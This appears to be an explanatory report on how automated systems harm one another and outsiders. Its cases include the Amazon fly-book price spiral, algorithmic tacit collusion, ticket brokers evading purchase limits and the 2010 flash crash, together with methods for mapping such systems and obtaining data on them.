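# Adversarial interactions among automated systems in trading, advertising, content ranking and cybersecurity

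## What it means for automated systems to work against one another

Trading, online advertising, content ranking and computer security all rely on programs that act too fast for a person to approve each step, and these programs constantly interact with programs owned by others. One trading program's order changes the prices other trading programs use. One advertiser's bidding program raises the prices its rivals pay. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers study what happens when such programs leave one another or a third party worse off, even though each may be doing exactly what its owner set it up to do.

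Two booksellers on Amazon provided a small, clear example in April 2011. A member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory was looking for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a Nanopolitan blog post from the same month, records the prices of the two new copies as $1,730,045.91 from profnath and $2,198,177.95 from bordeebook.

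Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he could work out the pricing rules. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath's rule was presumably meant to keep its copy the cheapest by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, since it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book. With its long record of good ratings, it could list a copy at a premium and, if an order came in, buy one elsewhere and keep the difference.

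Write a for the smaller multiplier, b for the larger, and p(t) for bordeebook's price on day t. The program at profnath moves to a·p(t), bordeebook's program moves to b times that, and so

p(t+1) = a·b·p(t), which gives p(t) = (a·b)^t · p(0).

If a·b, the product of the two multipliers, is above 1, the price grows without limit. If it is below 1, the price shrinks towards zero, and if it is exactly 1, the price stays constant. Here a·b is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so the price rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled about every three days, even though one of the two programs always undercut the other.

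*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) retells the story with 0.9963 as the smaller multiplier. The Register (2011) gives 0.9983, but it was quoting Eisen, so its agreement adds little evidence. The prices are better evidence. Eisen watched them from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report relayed in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), so there were ten daily steps. Starting from $2,198,177.95, ten steps with 0.9983 give about $23,698,697, which is about $40 above the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93. Ten steps with 0.9963 give about $23.23 million. So 0.9983 is right, though the error doesn't affect Chiodo and Müller's argument.

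On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Soon afterwards bordeebook's price was $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Bordeebook's program was evidently still running the same rule, and the spiral had stopped because profnath's price no longer rose in response. Extrapolating the formula back from the first prices Eisen's laboratory saw gives about 41 days for the climb from $134.97 to $2.2 million. If the two programs started anywhere near the lower price, nobody at either business had looked at the listing for six weeks. Faster repricing makes this worse. Chiodo and Müller calculate that at ten cycles a second instead of one a day, a $20 book would pass $2 million in under five seconds.

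Schwartz (2026) reports in a law review note, *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, that standard pricing programs for online retailers now generally let the seller set a floor and a ceiling. A ceiling would have capped the fly book's price but not changed the rule used to calculate it. Schwartz notes that pricing by a simple multiple of a competitor's price is still typical.

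### The terms

An *automated system* is a program that acts without a person approving each action. It may follow fixed rules, as both booksellers' programs did, or it may have learned from data. It may also use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose its actions. The definition deliberately includes simple programs as well as sophisticated ones. Schwartz cites a 2023 working paper by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, which found that a learning program facing a simple rule-following program was even more prone to high prices than two learning programs facing each other.

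An *adversarial interaction* is one in which one system's gain is another's loss, or in which each system's response worsens the outcome for the others, whether or not anyone intended it. "The others" includes *outsiders*, meaning people or organisations that run none of the interacting systems but are harmed by their interaction. Otherwise the definition would exclude cases where two systems stop competing at their customers' expense. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) uses a narrower definition of a multi-agent failure, in which a system behaves in ways that damage its own results because of what other systems do. That definition fits the fly book, since neither seller could hope for a sale at those prices, but it excludes every case in which the participants prosper.

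In a *feedback loop*, a system's output affects what others do, and their actions become its next input. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The booksellers were in a feedback loop but far from an equilibrium, because on any day of the price spiral either could have done better by setting a price that somebody might pay.

*Tacit collusion* is behaviour that keeps profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication, and unlike the spiral, it can be an equilibrium. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a book, and a hundred customers will buy it at up to $20 from whichever seller is cheaper, splitting evenly when the prices are equal. With both at $20, each seller earns $500. A seller who cuts to $19 and takes the whole market earns $900, so the high price does not last. If both sellers instead use programs that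 match any cut before the next customer arrives, a cut to $19 leaves the customers evenly split and earns each seller $450. Neither seller gains by changing its price alone, so both stay at $20.

The outcome in that example depends on how quickly the system responds. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) observe that online retailers with faster pricing technology respond quickly to slower rivals, and they build a model of the effect. In the model, all firms can obtain higher prices if one adopts the superior technology. If every firm reprices automatically at high frequency, they can sustain collusive prices without traditional strategies such as threatening a price war against anyone who cuts prices.

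### Four patterns

Most of the cases that investigators meet fall under one of these:

- A race for a fixed prize. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three restaurant-booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their own users, until diners go hungry while tables stand empty.
- Exploitation of another system's rule. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon ran a tool, Project Nessie, which raised prices where it predicted that rival shops' pricing programs would follow.
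- A feedback loop. Two booksellers' programs multiply each other's prices up to $23.7 million.
- Tacit collusion at outsiders' cost. Two retailers' programs match each other so promptly that neither gains by cutting, and customers pay more.

These categories can overlap. If the allegation is right, Project Nessie exploited a rule in rivals' pricing programs, yet the rivals need not have lost anything. The complaint puts Amazon's extra profit at over a billion dollars, but the rivals that followed its prices upwards were also selling at higher prices. Schwartz calls such programs "gullible" because they automatically copy a competitor's price, which lets the competitor trick them into profitability. Shoppers bore the loss, so the same conduct was exploitation between the programs and very like tacit collusion in its effect on everyone else.

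Other cases are harder to classify. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company independently works out that two in the morning is the best time to switch everything on, because demand is lowest then. Since their systems all reach the same sensible answer, everything switches on together and the grid becomes unstable. The low-demand hour could be called a fixed prize, but no company is trying to get to it before the others.

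### Intent and effect

"Did somebody mean this to happen?" is a poor first question for an investigation because it combines three separate questions: what the developer wanted, what the system was optimising (if anything), and who was harmed.

In the fly book case, the sellers' aims did not match what their programs did. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition, and the other probably wanted a margin on a book it would have to buy in, but each program simply multiplied the other seller's price without optimising anything. This harmed the sellers themselves and, slightly, a laboratory that wanted a new copy. In the case of Project Nessie, the alleged aim and the tool's alleged function match much more closely. The complaint describes a company that wanted higher prices and a tool that estimated how likely competitors were to follow an increase. It alleges that shoppers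 paid more as a result, including some who never used Amazon. These claims remain allegations. Amazon lost its motion to dismiss in September 2024, but that ruling only allowed the claim to go forward.

Researchers often sort cases by intent alone. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, distinguishes pricing programs that interacted in unexpected ways from programs designed to fix prices. Chiodo and Müller likewise use "collision" for accidental cases and "collusion" for systems that deliberately combine to break rules. Tacit collusion fits neither category because it requires no purpose. A widely used 2015 taxonomy by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke has four scenarios, ranging from programs that carry out a human cartel's agreement to programs sophisticated enough to learn on their own that cooperation is profitable. Schwartz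 adds a fifth, at the unsophisticated end. Schwartz argues that if Amazon's competitors used gullible enough programs, prices would have moved together whatever Amazon had designed. Amazon's intention would then matter to a court but make little difference to the prices shoppers paid.

An agreement between firms matters to a court because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, does not reach firms that merely follow one another's prices without one. The FTC challenged Project Nessie under its separate and rarely used power against unfair methods of competition, not under the Sherman Act. An investigator who looks only for an agreement will therefore miss harm that could be found by starting from prices.

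Harm from interacting systems can be deliberate. Manheim's definition neither requires malice nor excludes it, and one of his examples involves intentional manipulation of electricity prices. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria everyone knows. An owner of power plants or lines needs only that knowledge to schedule maintenance in a way that moves prices to its advantage. Enron, the American energy company, did this legally.

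Deliberate manipulation and unintended harm can also occur in the same event. In Chiodo and Müller's account of the US stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, a trader placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and other firms' trading programs amplified the fall without anyone planning it. Neither heading alone fits such an event, so the three questions need separate answers for each system involved.

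### Why testing a system alone misses the harm

Chiodo and Müller write of algorithms that are "perfectly safe in isolation" and become a problem when they meet. The program at profnath is an example. If its owner had tested it on a year of recorded competitor prices, it would have passed, because each time it would have returned a figure 0.17% below the competitor's, as the owner wanted. But the test would have missed the failure, which arose only because the competitor's prices responded to the program's, and recorded prices do not respond. Manheim describes a related failure, accidental steering, in which several systems together push their shared environment into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. The system that fails does not, and perhaps cannot, cause the failure on its own, so testing it alone will not reveal the failure.

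Running the two booksellers' programs against each other for only a few simulated days would have exposed the spiral, because bordeebook's program *reacted* every day but its rule never changed. Joint testing is harder when a competitor *adapts*, meaning that it changes its rule, because a test against its current program becomes outdated once the competitor has seen the new system at work.

Trivedi and colleagues give this a definition. A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. A learning problem has *endogenous non-stationarity* when deploying a policy changes how the environment behaves, or what reward the system gets, because other actors adapt to that policy. "Endogenous" separates this from changes that would have come anyway, such as the seasons. Those other actors may be people, institutions or programs, and they move at different speeds: an AI developer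 can change a model in days, while a regulator may need years. The resulting loss is the difference between two scores:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here π is the policy. J_train is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the world kept behaving as it does in the historical data. J_deploy is the same total after the others have responded and changed how the world behaves.

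Their stronger claim is that optimising alone is "self-undermining", meaning that past some point the adjustment that most improves the training score lowers the score in deployment. The mathematical result behind this claim needs four assumptions. The other actors must give their best response to the policy. Those responses must vary smoothly as the policy varies. The patterns that the policy exploits must depend on the others not adapting, so that an improvement in training would carry over to deployment if nobody reacted. And the others' adaptations must hurt the system that prompted them. Even then, the conclusion follows only if the harm from these responses outweighs the direct gain.

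Without that last condition, the proof establishes a gain and an offsetting loss but not which is bigger. The paper's prose goes further and treats self-undermining as a general property of any system that optimises alone among others that adapt. The proposition supports a narrower conclusion, that the outcome depends on how strongly the others respond, which has to be measured. Real participants, such as Bordeebook's program, also often fail to meet the assumption about best responses.

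Tacit collusion breaks a different assumption, that a rival's adaptation hurts the system that provoked it. When a rival's program learns to match high prices, the first system benefits. J_deploy can then exceed J_train, which makes the gap negative, and the developer sees a product doing better in the market than it did in the laboratory. Neither score includes the customers' loss. Trivedi and colleagues do have another quantity for this, the drop in social welfare when a new system moves a market from one equilibrium to a worse one. But one of the welfare measures they suggest is the sum of the actors' returns, which counts customers only if the person building the model has included them as actors.

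When two automated systems follow fixed rules, a developer can predict by hand how each will respond to the other. Trivedi and colleagues argue that modelling responses in this way fails in larger settings, because a new system creates situations for which no past data exist, other parties may react to the prediction itself, and the number of possible joint behaviours grows very rapidly. They call instead for tests in which the other parties update their behaviour in response to the system under test, but concede that no existing method yet meets all their requirements.

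Such a test also requires the tester to know which systems to include. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, not counting groups of three. Chiodo and Müller point out that the people who build or deploy a system often do not know what else is running where it will operate, so their proposals begin with registers and licences.

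## Mapping the systems involved and obtaining data on them

Even without a register of what is running, an investigator can usually name some of the participants in a market and work outwards from them. The first job is to answer six questions about each one:

1. Who acts? Name the program, its owner and anyone who approves its actions.
2. What does the system optimise? Note separately what its owner earns money from, because the two may differ.
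3. Which signals does it read?
4. How fast does it respond? Record separately how quickly it reacts and how quickly its rule changes.
5. How can it affect the others?
6. Which outsiders bear costs, and what kind of costs?

The next step is to draw an arrow from system A to system B wherever something A does changes something B reads. A closed path of arrows is a possible feedback loop. Four systems allow at most twelve arrows, few enough to check one at a time. Each answer also needs a note of its source, since a vendor's brochure deserves less trust than a company's internal email.

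### A worked map: online ticket sales

Concert tickets are often resold. The Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2025) distinguishes the primary market, where ticketing firms sell to the public, from the secondary market, where buyers resell. Brokers buy tickets in the primary market to resell them. Ticket sellers run filters meant to stop any one buyer from buying too many.

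The brokers' side is unusually well documented because of the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed in July against Elite Events, a broker in the US state of Georgia. Elite Events settled, so no court has tested the evidence. The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, and its parent Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. That case is still in dispute. Live Nation told the judge in October 2026 that the agency was targeting it for failing to block abuse perfectly (Eslinger, 2026, *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster*). The FTC replied in November that the companies could not escape the suit by blaming scalpers (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). There is much less evidence on automated repricing, and it comes from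 companies that sell the service, as in Stage Front's *Why Automation Is No Longer Optional for Ticket Brokers*.

| System | Optimises | Reads | Responds | Affects others by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's buying operation | Resale profit | Social media, sale alerts, artists' popularity, resale trends | Buys as soon as sales open; changes accounts after blocks | Taking tickets; giving the filter false identities | FTC allegations, settled |
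| Ticket seller's filter | Compliance with ticket limits, though its owner also earns resale fees | Names, addresses, card numbers, cookies, IP addresses (which identify computers on a network) | At checkout, with some cancellations later | Blocking purchases, which leads brokers to change methods | FTC allegations, contested |
| Repricing software | Sales of a broker's stock under preset rules | "Market conditions", probably including rival prices | In real time | Changing prices that other repricing programs may read | Stage Front's advertising |
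| Resale marketplace | Presumably fee income | Listings and sales | Continuously | Giving brokers an outlet and showing everyone the prices | FTC allegations, in part |

Fans are the main outsiders. The FTC alleges that Elite Events used at least 55 accounts to buy 409 tickets to one Tate McRae concert in Cleveland, despite a limit of between four and eight. It paid $50 to $75 each and resold them for about $120 to $200. Some fans paid the higher price. Others presumably stayed at home, and sales records don't include them. The map should also include genuine buyers whom the filter turns away by mistake, though only the ticket seller could count them.

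The broker's profit is a poor measure of what fans lost. Elite Events allegedly made over $3.5 million on 86,869 tickets to events where it broke the limit, or about $40 a ticket, yet the FTC says it often charged markups of 100% to 500%. Fees, commissions and tickets that sold badly may explain the difference. Estimating fans' loss properly would also require knowing what they would have paid without Elite Events, since other brokers might have bought the same seats.

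Elite Events relied mainly on hundreds of hired buyers, many of them overseas, who used browsers that ran several accounts at once. New buyers had to get approval before paying. This operation wasn't an automated system in the strict sense, but it belongs on the map because the filter responded to it much as it would to a bot. The law may also cover ticket buying without bots. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, summarised a 2016 law as restricting ticket-buying software, but in April 2026 a Maryland judge refused to dismiss a case against resellers who argued that they used no bots (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*).

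The arrows form three possible loops. One runs between the filter and the broker. In February 2025 an Elite Events manager wrote that all its buyers would get proxies, services that hide a computer's real IP address, because accounts were "getting busted". In a later suit against another broker, REPS, the FTC alleges that staff made small changes to names or addresses after a block, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*. Another loop may run between repricing programs that read each other's prices, as the two booksellers' programs did.

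The remaining loop is easier to overlook because it passes through both markets. Brokers' purchases help an event sell out, scarcity raises resale prices, and high resale prices encourage brokers to buy tickets to the artist's next concert. The FTC alleges separate links in this loop, that Elite Events monitored resale trends and that scalpers worsened the shortages, but no one has measured how strong the whole loop is. An investigator could start by checking whether brokers buy more tickets to an artist's later dates after resale prices rise for reasons unrelated to their own purchases.

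### Three checklists applied to the same map

Manheim's five failure modes are most useful for examining a single arrow. *Input spoofing*, feeding false evidence to another system, covers the invented names, the proxies and the thousands of virtual card numbers. *Adversarial optimisation* means using a model of the victim to find cases that it handles badly. For example, according to Elite Events' written guidance, agents could open several Ticketmaster accounts with one Gmail address by moving the full stops in it. *Coordination failure*, a clash between parties with compatible goals, describes a filter that turns away a genuine fan. *Goal co-option*, in which an opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, matches nothing alleged against Elite Events.

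*Accidental steering* needs a little mathematics. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i chooses an amount x_i without seeing the others' amounts. Every agent's result is

G = a + Σx_i if Σx_i ≤ T, and G = a − Σx_i if Σx_i > T,

where a is a constant, Σx_i is everyone's total and T is a threshold. Suppose that resale buyers will take 1,000 tickets at a profitable price. Three brokers who buy 300 each stay below the threshold. If each buys 400, the total is 1,200 and all three do badly, although any one of them could have sold 400 alone.

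Manheim's focus on damage to an agent's own results leaves out harm to fans. It also fits the FTC's central allegation awkwardly, because a filter that fails may still make money for its owner. Manheim explicitly sets aside systems whose measures are checked against results they helped to produce, such as crime predictions that send police to an area where they then find more crime. The scarcity loop is one of these systems, because a broker that predicts a sell-out and buys 400 tickets helps make its prediction come true.

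*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is wanted. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, *conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and *collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as in a market. On Live Nation's account, Ticketmaster's filter is in conflict with the brokers, who sometimes get past it. On the FTC's account, the company tacitly coordinates with the brokers, which is closer to collusion. The category therefore depends on the disputed facts. Internal documents are more direct evidence of those facts than purchase data, and the FTC cites one from 2021 in which the company rejected outside identity checks as "too effective".

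The seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues add catch more of the map:

- *Information asymmetries*: fans cannot see how many accounts one broker controls.
- *Network effects*: many brokers may depend on one supplier. Automatiq, which sells resale software, claims that 60% of secondary-market activity flows through it. The figure is unverified, and handling a sale is different from setting its price, but a shared pricing rule could make supposed competitors move together.
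- *Selection pressures*: filters catch careless brokers first, and Elite Events generally hired people who already had experience of getting round them.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: this covers all three loops.
- *Commitment and trust*: a published ticket limit is a promise on which fans cannot rely.
- *Emergent agency*: hundreds of small purchases looked like one large buyer, but a manager was directing them, so nothing emerged.
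- *Multi-agent security*: accounts that each look harmless can defeat a limit together.

The list is so broad that almost everything matches some factor on it, so a match is little help in identifying the largest problem. Hammond and colleagues warn that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They include harm to outsiders among the implications for governance and ethics, but don't use it to define any of the three failure modes.

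"Machine behaviour", a 2019 article in *Nature* by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, sets out a research programme for studying machines partly as biologists study animals. It adapts four questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the behaviour developed, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Researchers can apply these questions to a single machine, a group of machines, or people and machines together. The last level includes Elite Events' hired buyers. The question about function is the most useful here because investigators can use it to examine why a weak filter might survive, with resale fees as one possible reason. The article gives investigators no test for whether something has gone wrong, so it is more useful for explaining a known harm than for finding one.

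### Where the data come from

The Ticketmaster case shows that only those who hold the records can detect some patterns. According to the FTC, an internal review found that five brokers had 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of about 39 tickets per account. A fan who bought eight tickets to each of five concerts would have about as many, so the pattern appears only after someone links the accounts to their owners, which outsiders cannot do.

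Researchers have used exchange message records to measure speed races. These records list orders, changes, cancellations and failed attempts with precise times, and they usually identify the firm that sent each message. They don't include a program's reason for sending a message, each set covers only one exchange, and most are confidential.

Public blockchains are shared ledgers that anyone can read, so trading programs that use them leave a permanent record. The ledger shows account addresses rather than owners, so the problem of one buyer with many accounts arises again. Some offers are never recorded, including many of the losing attempts in a race.

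Advertisement libraries are public databases of the advertisements a platform has shown. They help auditors check who sees which advertisement, but they generally leave out the losing bids, which are needed to reconstruct how bidding programs affected each other. Some are also hard to use. After the European Commission fined the social network X in December 2025, partly over its library, X promised better search, fuller entries and automated retrieval, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

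An agent's logs can record its instructions, the tools it used and the results it received. Logs from language-model agents may also include the model's written reasoning, but that text is not a reliable account of what caused an action. The operator decides what to keep, and one operator's logs cover only one side of an interaction. Incident databases have wider coverage but less detail. They rely heavily on press reports, so their counts reflect what journalists noticed, and they may never include a harm that arose between two companies' systems. Chiodo and Müller note that with social media bots, people often learn only afterwards that several algorithms had interacted.

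### Platform data under Article 40

Social media research once relied on access that platforms gave voluntarily and could withdraw. Twitter, now X, ended its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), there were some 25 of these by September 2026, the newest being ChatGPT, which the EU classed as a search engine.

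Researchers can get platform data by two routes, which a Commission official described at a Paris meeting in November 2026 (reported in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*). The first gives eligible researchers public data such as posts, likes and shares. The second requires a regulator's approval and covers internal data, such as what individual users saw or the results of the platform's own tests of its algorithms. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what to request. Applicants must show that they have no commercial interest, can keep the data secure and are studying systemic risks, such as threats to democratic debate or to minors' mental health.

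Practice lags well behind the law on both routes. X's €120 million fine was partly for obstructing access to public data. The Commission accepted X's revised remedies in July 2026 and gave it six months to carry them out, although an advisory board of regulators had called the overall plan insufficient. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, cites a tracker of applications in which X had not granted any researcher direct access. The tracker relies on correspondence that researchers choose to share, so it may over-represent failures.

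The Irish regulator matters most for access to internal data because most of the designated services have their EU base in Ireland. When the law firm Matheson wrote *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, some time after February 2026, the regulator had not yet used its power and had reportedly rejected one application. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, predefined datasets. Aggregated data is of little use for studying interactions because the order of individual events matters.

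Even with full access, researchers would rely on evidence the platform supplies about itself, so the official in Paris recommended cross-checking it against advertisement libraries, transparency reports and court documents. The Commission's public database, which holds over 45 billion moderation decisions, is another check. Article 40 also applies only to the platform, and other people own the programs that post, bid or buy there. A study of how these programs interact with the platform would still need records from their owners.

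### Choosing a method

Researchers should choose a method that suits their question, but they often choose one that suits the available data. Even controlled experiments can give misleading estimates of cause and effect when systems interact. Suppose that brokers buy 400 tickets to a concert, spread evenly across accounts, and the seller tries a stricter filter on a random half of all accounts. Brokers' purchases through the filtered accounts fall from 200 to 20, and they buy the other 180 through the unfiltered accounts, where their purchases rise to 380. Comparing the halves suggests that the filter cuts broker purchases by about 95%, even though brokers still buy 400 tickets. Assigning the filter by concert instead of by account would reduce the problem, but brokers could still switch concerts.

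| Question | Method | What it can prove | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in this event, and in what order? | Reconstruction from records | The sequence of actions and who took them | Records are missing, or investigators mistake sequence for cause |
| How often does this happen, and what does it cost? | Measurement on live data | Frequency and size in the market observed | The data omit failed attempts or excluded people, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |
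| Could these programs produce the harm together? | Simulation | That the programs can produce it under the chosen settings | Simulated participants behave unlike real ones, or small changes of setting reverse the result |
| Under what conditions must the harm follow? | Mathematical model | That the result holds whenever the assumptions do | Real systems break the assumptions, often the one about best responses |
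| How does a system treat different people or inputs? | Audit from outside, with chosen inputs | Differences in output for the cases tested | The system changes, or other participants cause the difference |
| Does changing one thing cause another? | Controlled experiment | The effect of the change in the setting tested | The change spills over to the comparison group, or the effect differs at full scale |

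## Reconstructing a market collapse: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, but no news that afternoon could explain the size of the fall or the speed of the recovery. Two federal agencies investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. They published their main report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), almost five months later. It was unusually detailed because the CFTC had records showing which account made each futures trade.

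### How the market worked

The investigation centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal on a later date. The two sides of an E-mini settle in cash, at $50 per index point, so when the index is at 1,100 one contract represents $55,000 of shares. A buyer is *long* and gains if the index rises, while a seller is *short* and gains if it falls. A fund that owns shares may sell E-minis as a *hedge*, so that a gain on the contracts offsets a loss on the shares.

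All E-mini contracts trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) in a single *order book*, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The *bid* is the highest buying price in the book, and the *ask* is the lowest selling price. A *limit order* sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A *market order* trades immediately against the best offers in the book. The book's *depth* is the quantity waiting in it.

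Depth determines how far a large order moves the price. In early May 2010 the best bid was usually for about 500 contracts, and prices moved in steps, or *ticks*, of 0.25 points. Suppose there are bids for 500 contracts at 1,100 and at each tick below. A market order to sell 1,200 contracts fills 500 at 1,100, 500 at 1,099.75 and 200 at 1,099.50. If there are bids for only 50 contracts at each tick, the same order pushes the price down to 1,094.25.

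A *market maker* continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. It risks holding contracts as their price falls, so it limits its *inventory*, the position it holds at any moment. *High-frequency traders* are firms whose programs react within thousandths of a second, trade very often and hold positions briefly. Some of them act as market makers, but nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to keep offering to buy.

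### The fall and the recovery

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The report doesn't name the company, but Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a New York Times article that identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The E-mini was at about 1,128.

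That rule made the speed of the sale depend on how much everyone else traded. At the average volume of the three previous days, 9% would have been about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. But the market was far busier on 6 May, and the program finished in about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and by about 2:41 had a net long position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, and the price fell by about 3%. Their heavy buying and selling also raised total volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

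A simplified version of the rule shows how this loop works. Let s(t) be the program's sales in minute t, and B the number of contracts that others trade each minute for their own reasons. Let k be the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands, counting the first sale. The total volume is then B + k·s(t), and

s(t+1) = 0.09 × (B + k·s(t)).

If B is 20,000 and buyers keep what they buy, k is 1 and the program's sales settle at about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, k is 5 and sales settle at about 3,270, even with no new investors. If k is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts. Nobody has measured k for 6 May, but the trading just before the low suggests that resale was common. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while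 adding only about 200 to their holdings. The agencies called this a "hot potato" effect.

By 2:45:28 the offers to buy left in the whole book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth that morning. The E-mini had reached 1,056, about 6.4% below its level at 2:32. An automatic safeguard at the exchange, Stop Logic, then halted trading for five seconds. It checks whether the next trades would set off a chain of *stop orders*, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If the chain would move the price more than six points, the exchange stops matching orders. Traders can still send and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

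When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and sold the other 40,000 or so during the recovery.

Many individual shares, however, were still falling. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Share-trading firms' programs paused when prices moved too sharply, and many firms withdrew their offers while staff checked the data. Some market makers had to keep an offer in the book at all times, and they did so with *stub quotes*, offers to buy at a cent or to sell at $100,000 that nobody expected to use. When the ordinary offers disappeared, customers' market orders reached the stub quotes. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had returned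 to normal prices.

### Who lost money

The most obvious losers were small investors with stop orders, which sold their shares automatically near the bottom. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, later estimated that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop orders. If those orders had sold at an average of 10% below the closing price, she said, the investors would have lost over $200 million. The 10% was an illustrative assumption, so the $200 million isn't a measured loss. The buyers made a corresponding gain unless the exchanges cancelled the trades.

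The exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. According to the report, this covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds, many of them for small investors. Anyone who sold a $50 share for $25 got no relief, because that price was only 50% away. Cancellation could also hurt traders who had done nothing wrong. If a trader bought that share at $15 and quickly resold it at $40, the exchange would cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the trader would have to pay perhaps $50 for another share to deliver to the buyer. Uncertainty about which trades would stand gave traders a reason not to buy during the collapse.

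### How the investigators worked

Soon after the market closed, CFTC staff demanded information from the ten traders with the largest E-mini positions, then wrote to others and interviewed major participants (CFTC, 2010). According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the agencies also collected data on over 19 billion shares traded that day and the best prices in more than 7,800 securities for every millisecond. They published preliminary findings on 18 May. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that these findings already singled out one firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m.

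The agencies tested possible causes against a timeline. An early rumour blamed a typing error in an order for Procter & Gamble shares. Such an error should have hit those shares before the wider market, but they reached their low nearly two minutes after the futures had turned. The order of the lows doesn't show which market started to fall first, so investigators also have to compare when the falls began. In this case, the agencies found no sign of such an error.

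A timeline of the crash must account for time zones, because the Chicago exchange records Central time, an hour behind New York. The accepted manuscript of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official report but labels the start of the sale, 2:32 p.m. Eastern, as Central time. A timeline built from that label would place the start of the sale after the recovery.

Their paper is the most detailed study of the futures trading. Kirilenko and Kyle had both worked for the CFTC, and the official report relied partly on the team's preliminary analysis, so agreement between the two documents isn't independent confirmation. The data covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and recorded the accounts on both sides, the price, the size, and which side had accepted a waiting offer. Times were accurate only to the second, but sequence numbers showed the order of trades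 within each second.

E-mini traders have no official labels, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it met three conditions over the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least ten contracts on at least one day.
- It ended the day holding, on average, no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- During the day, its position typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it finished.

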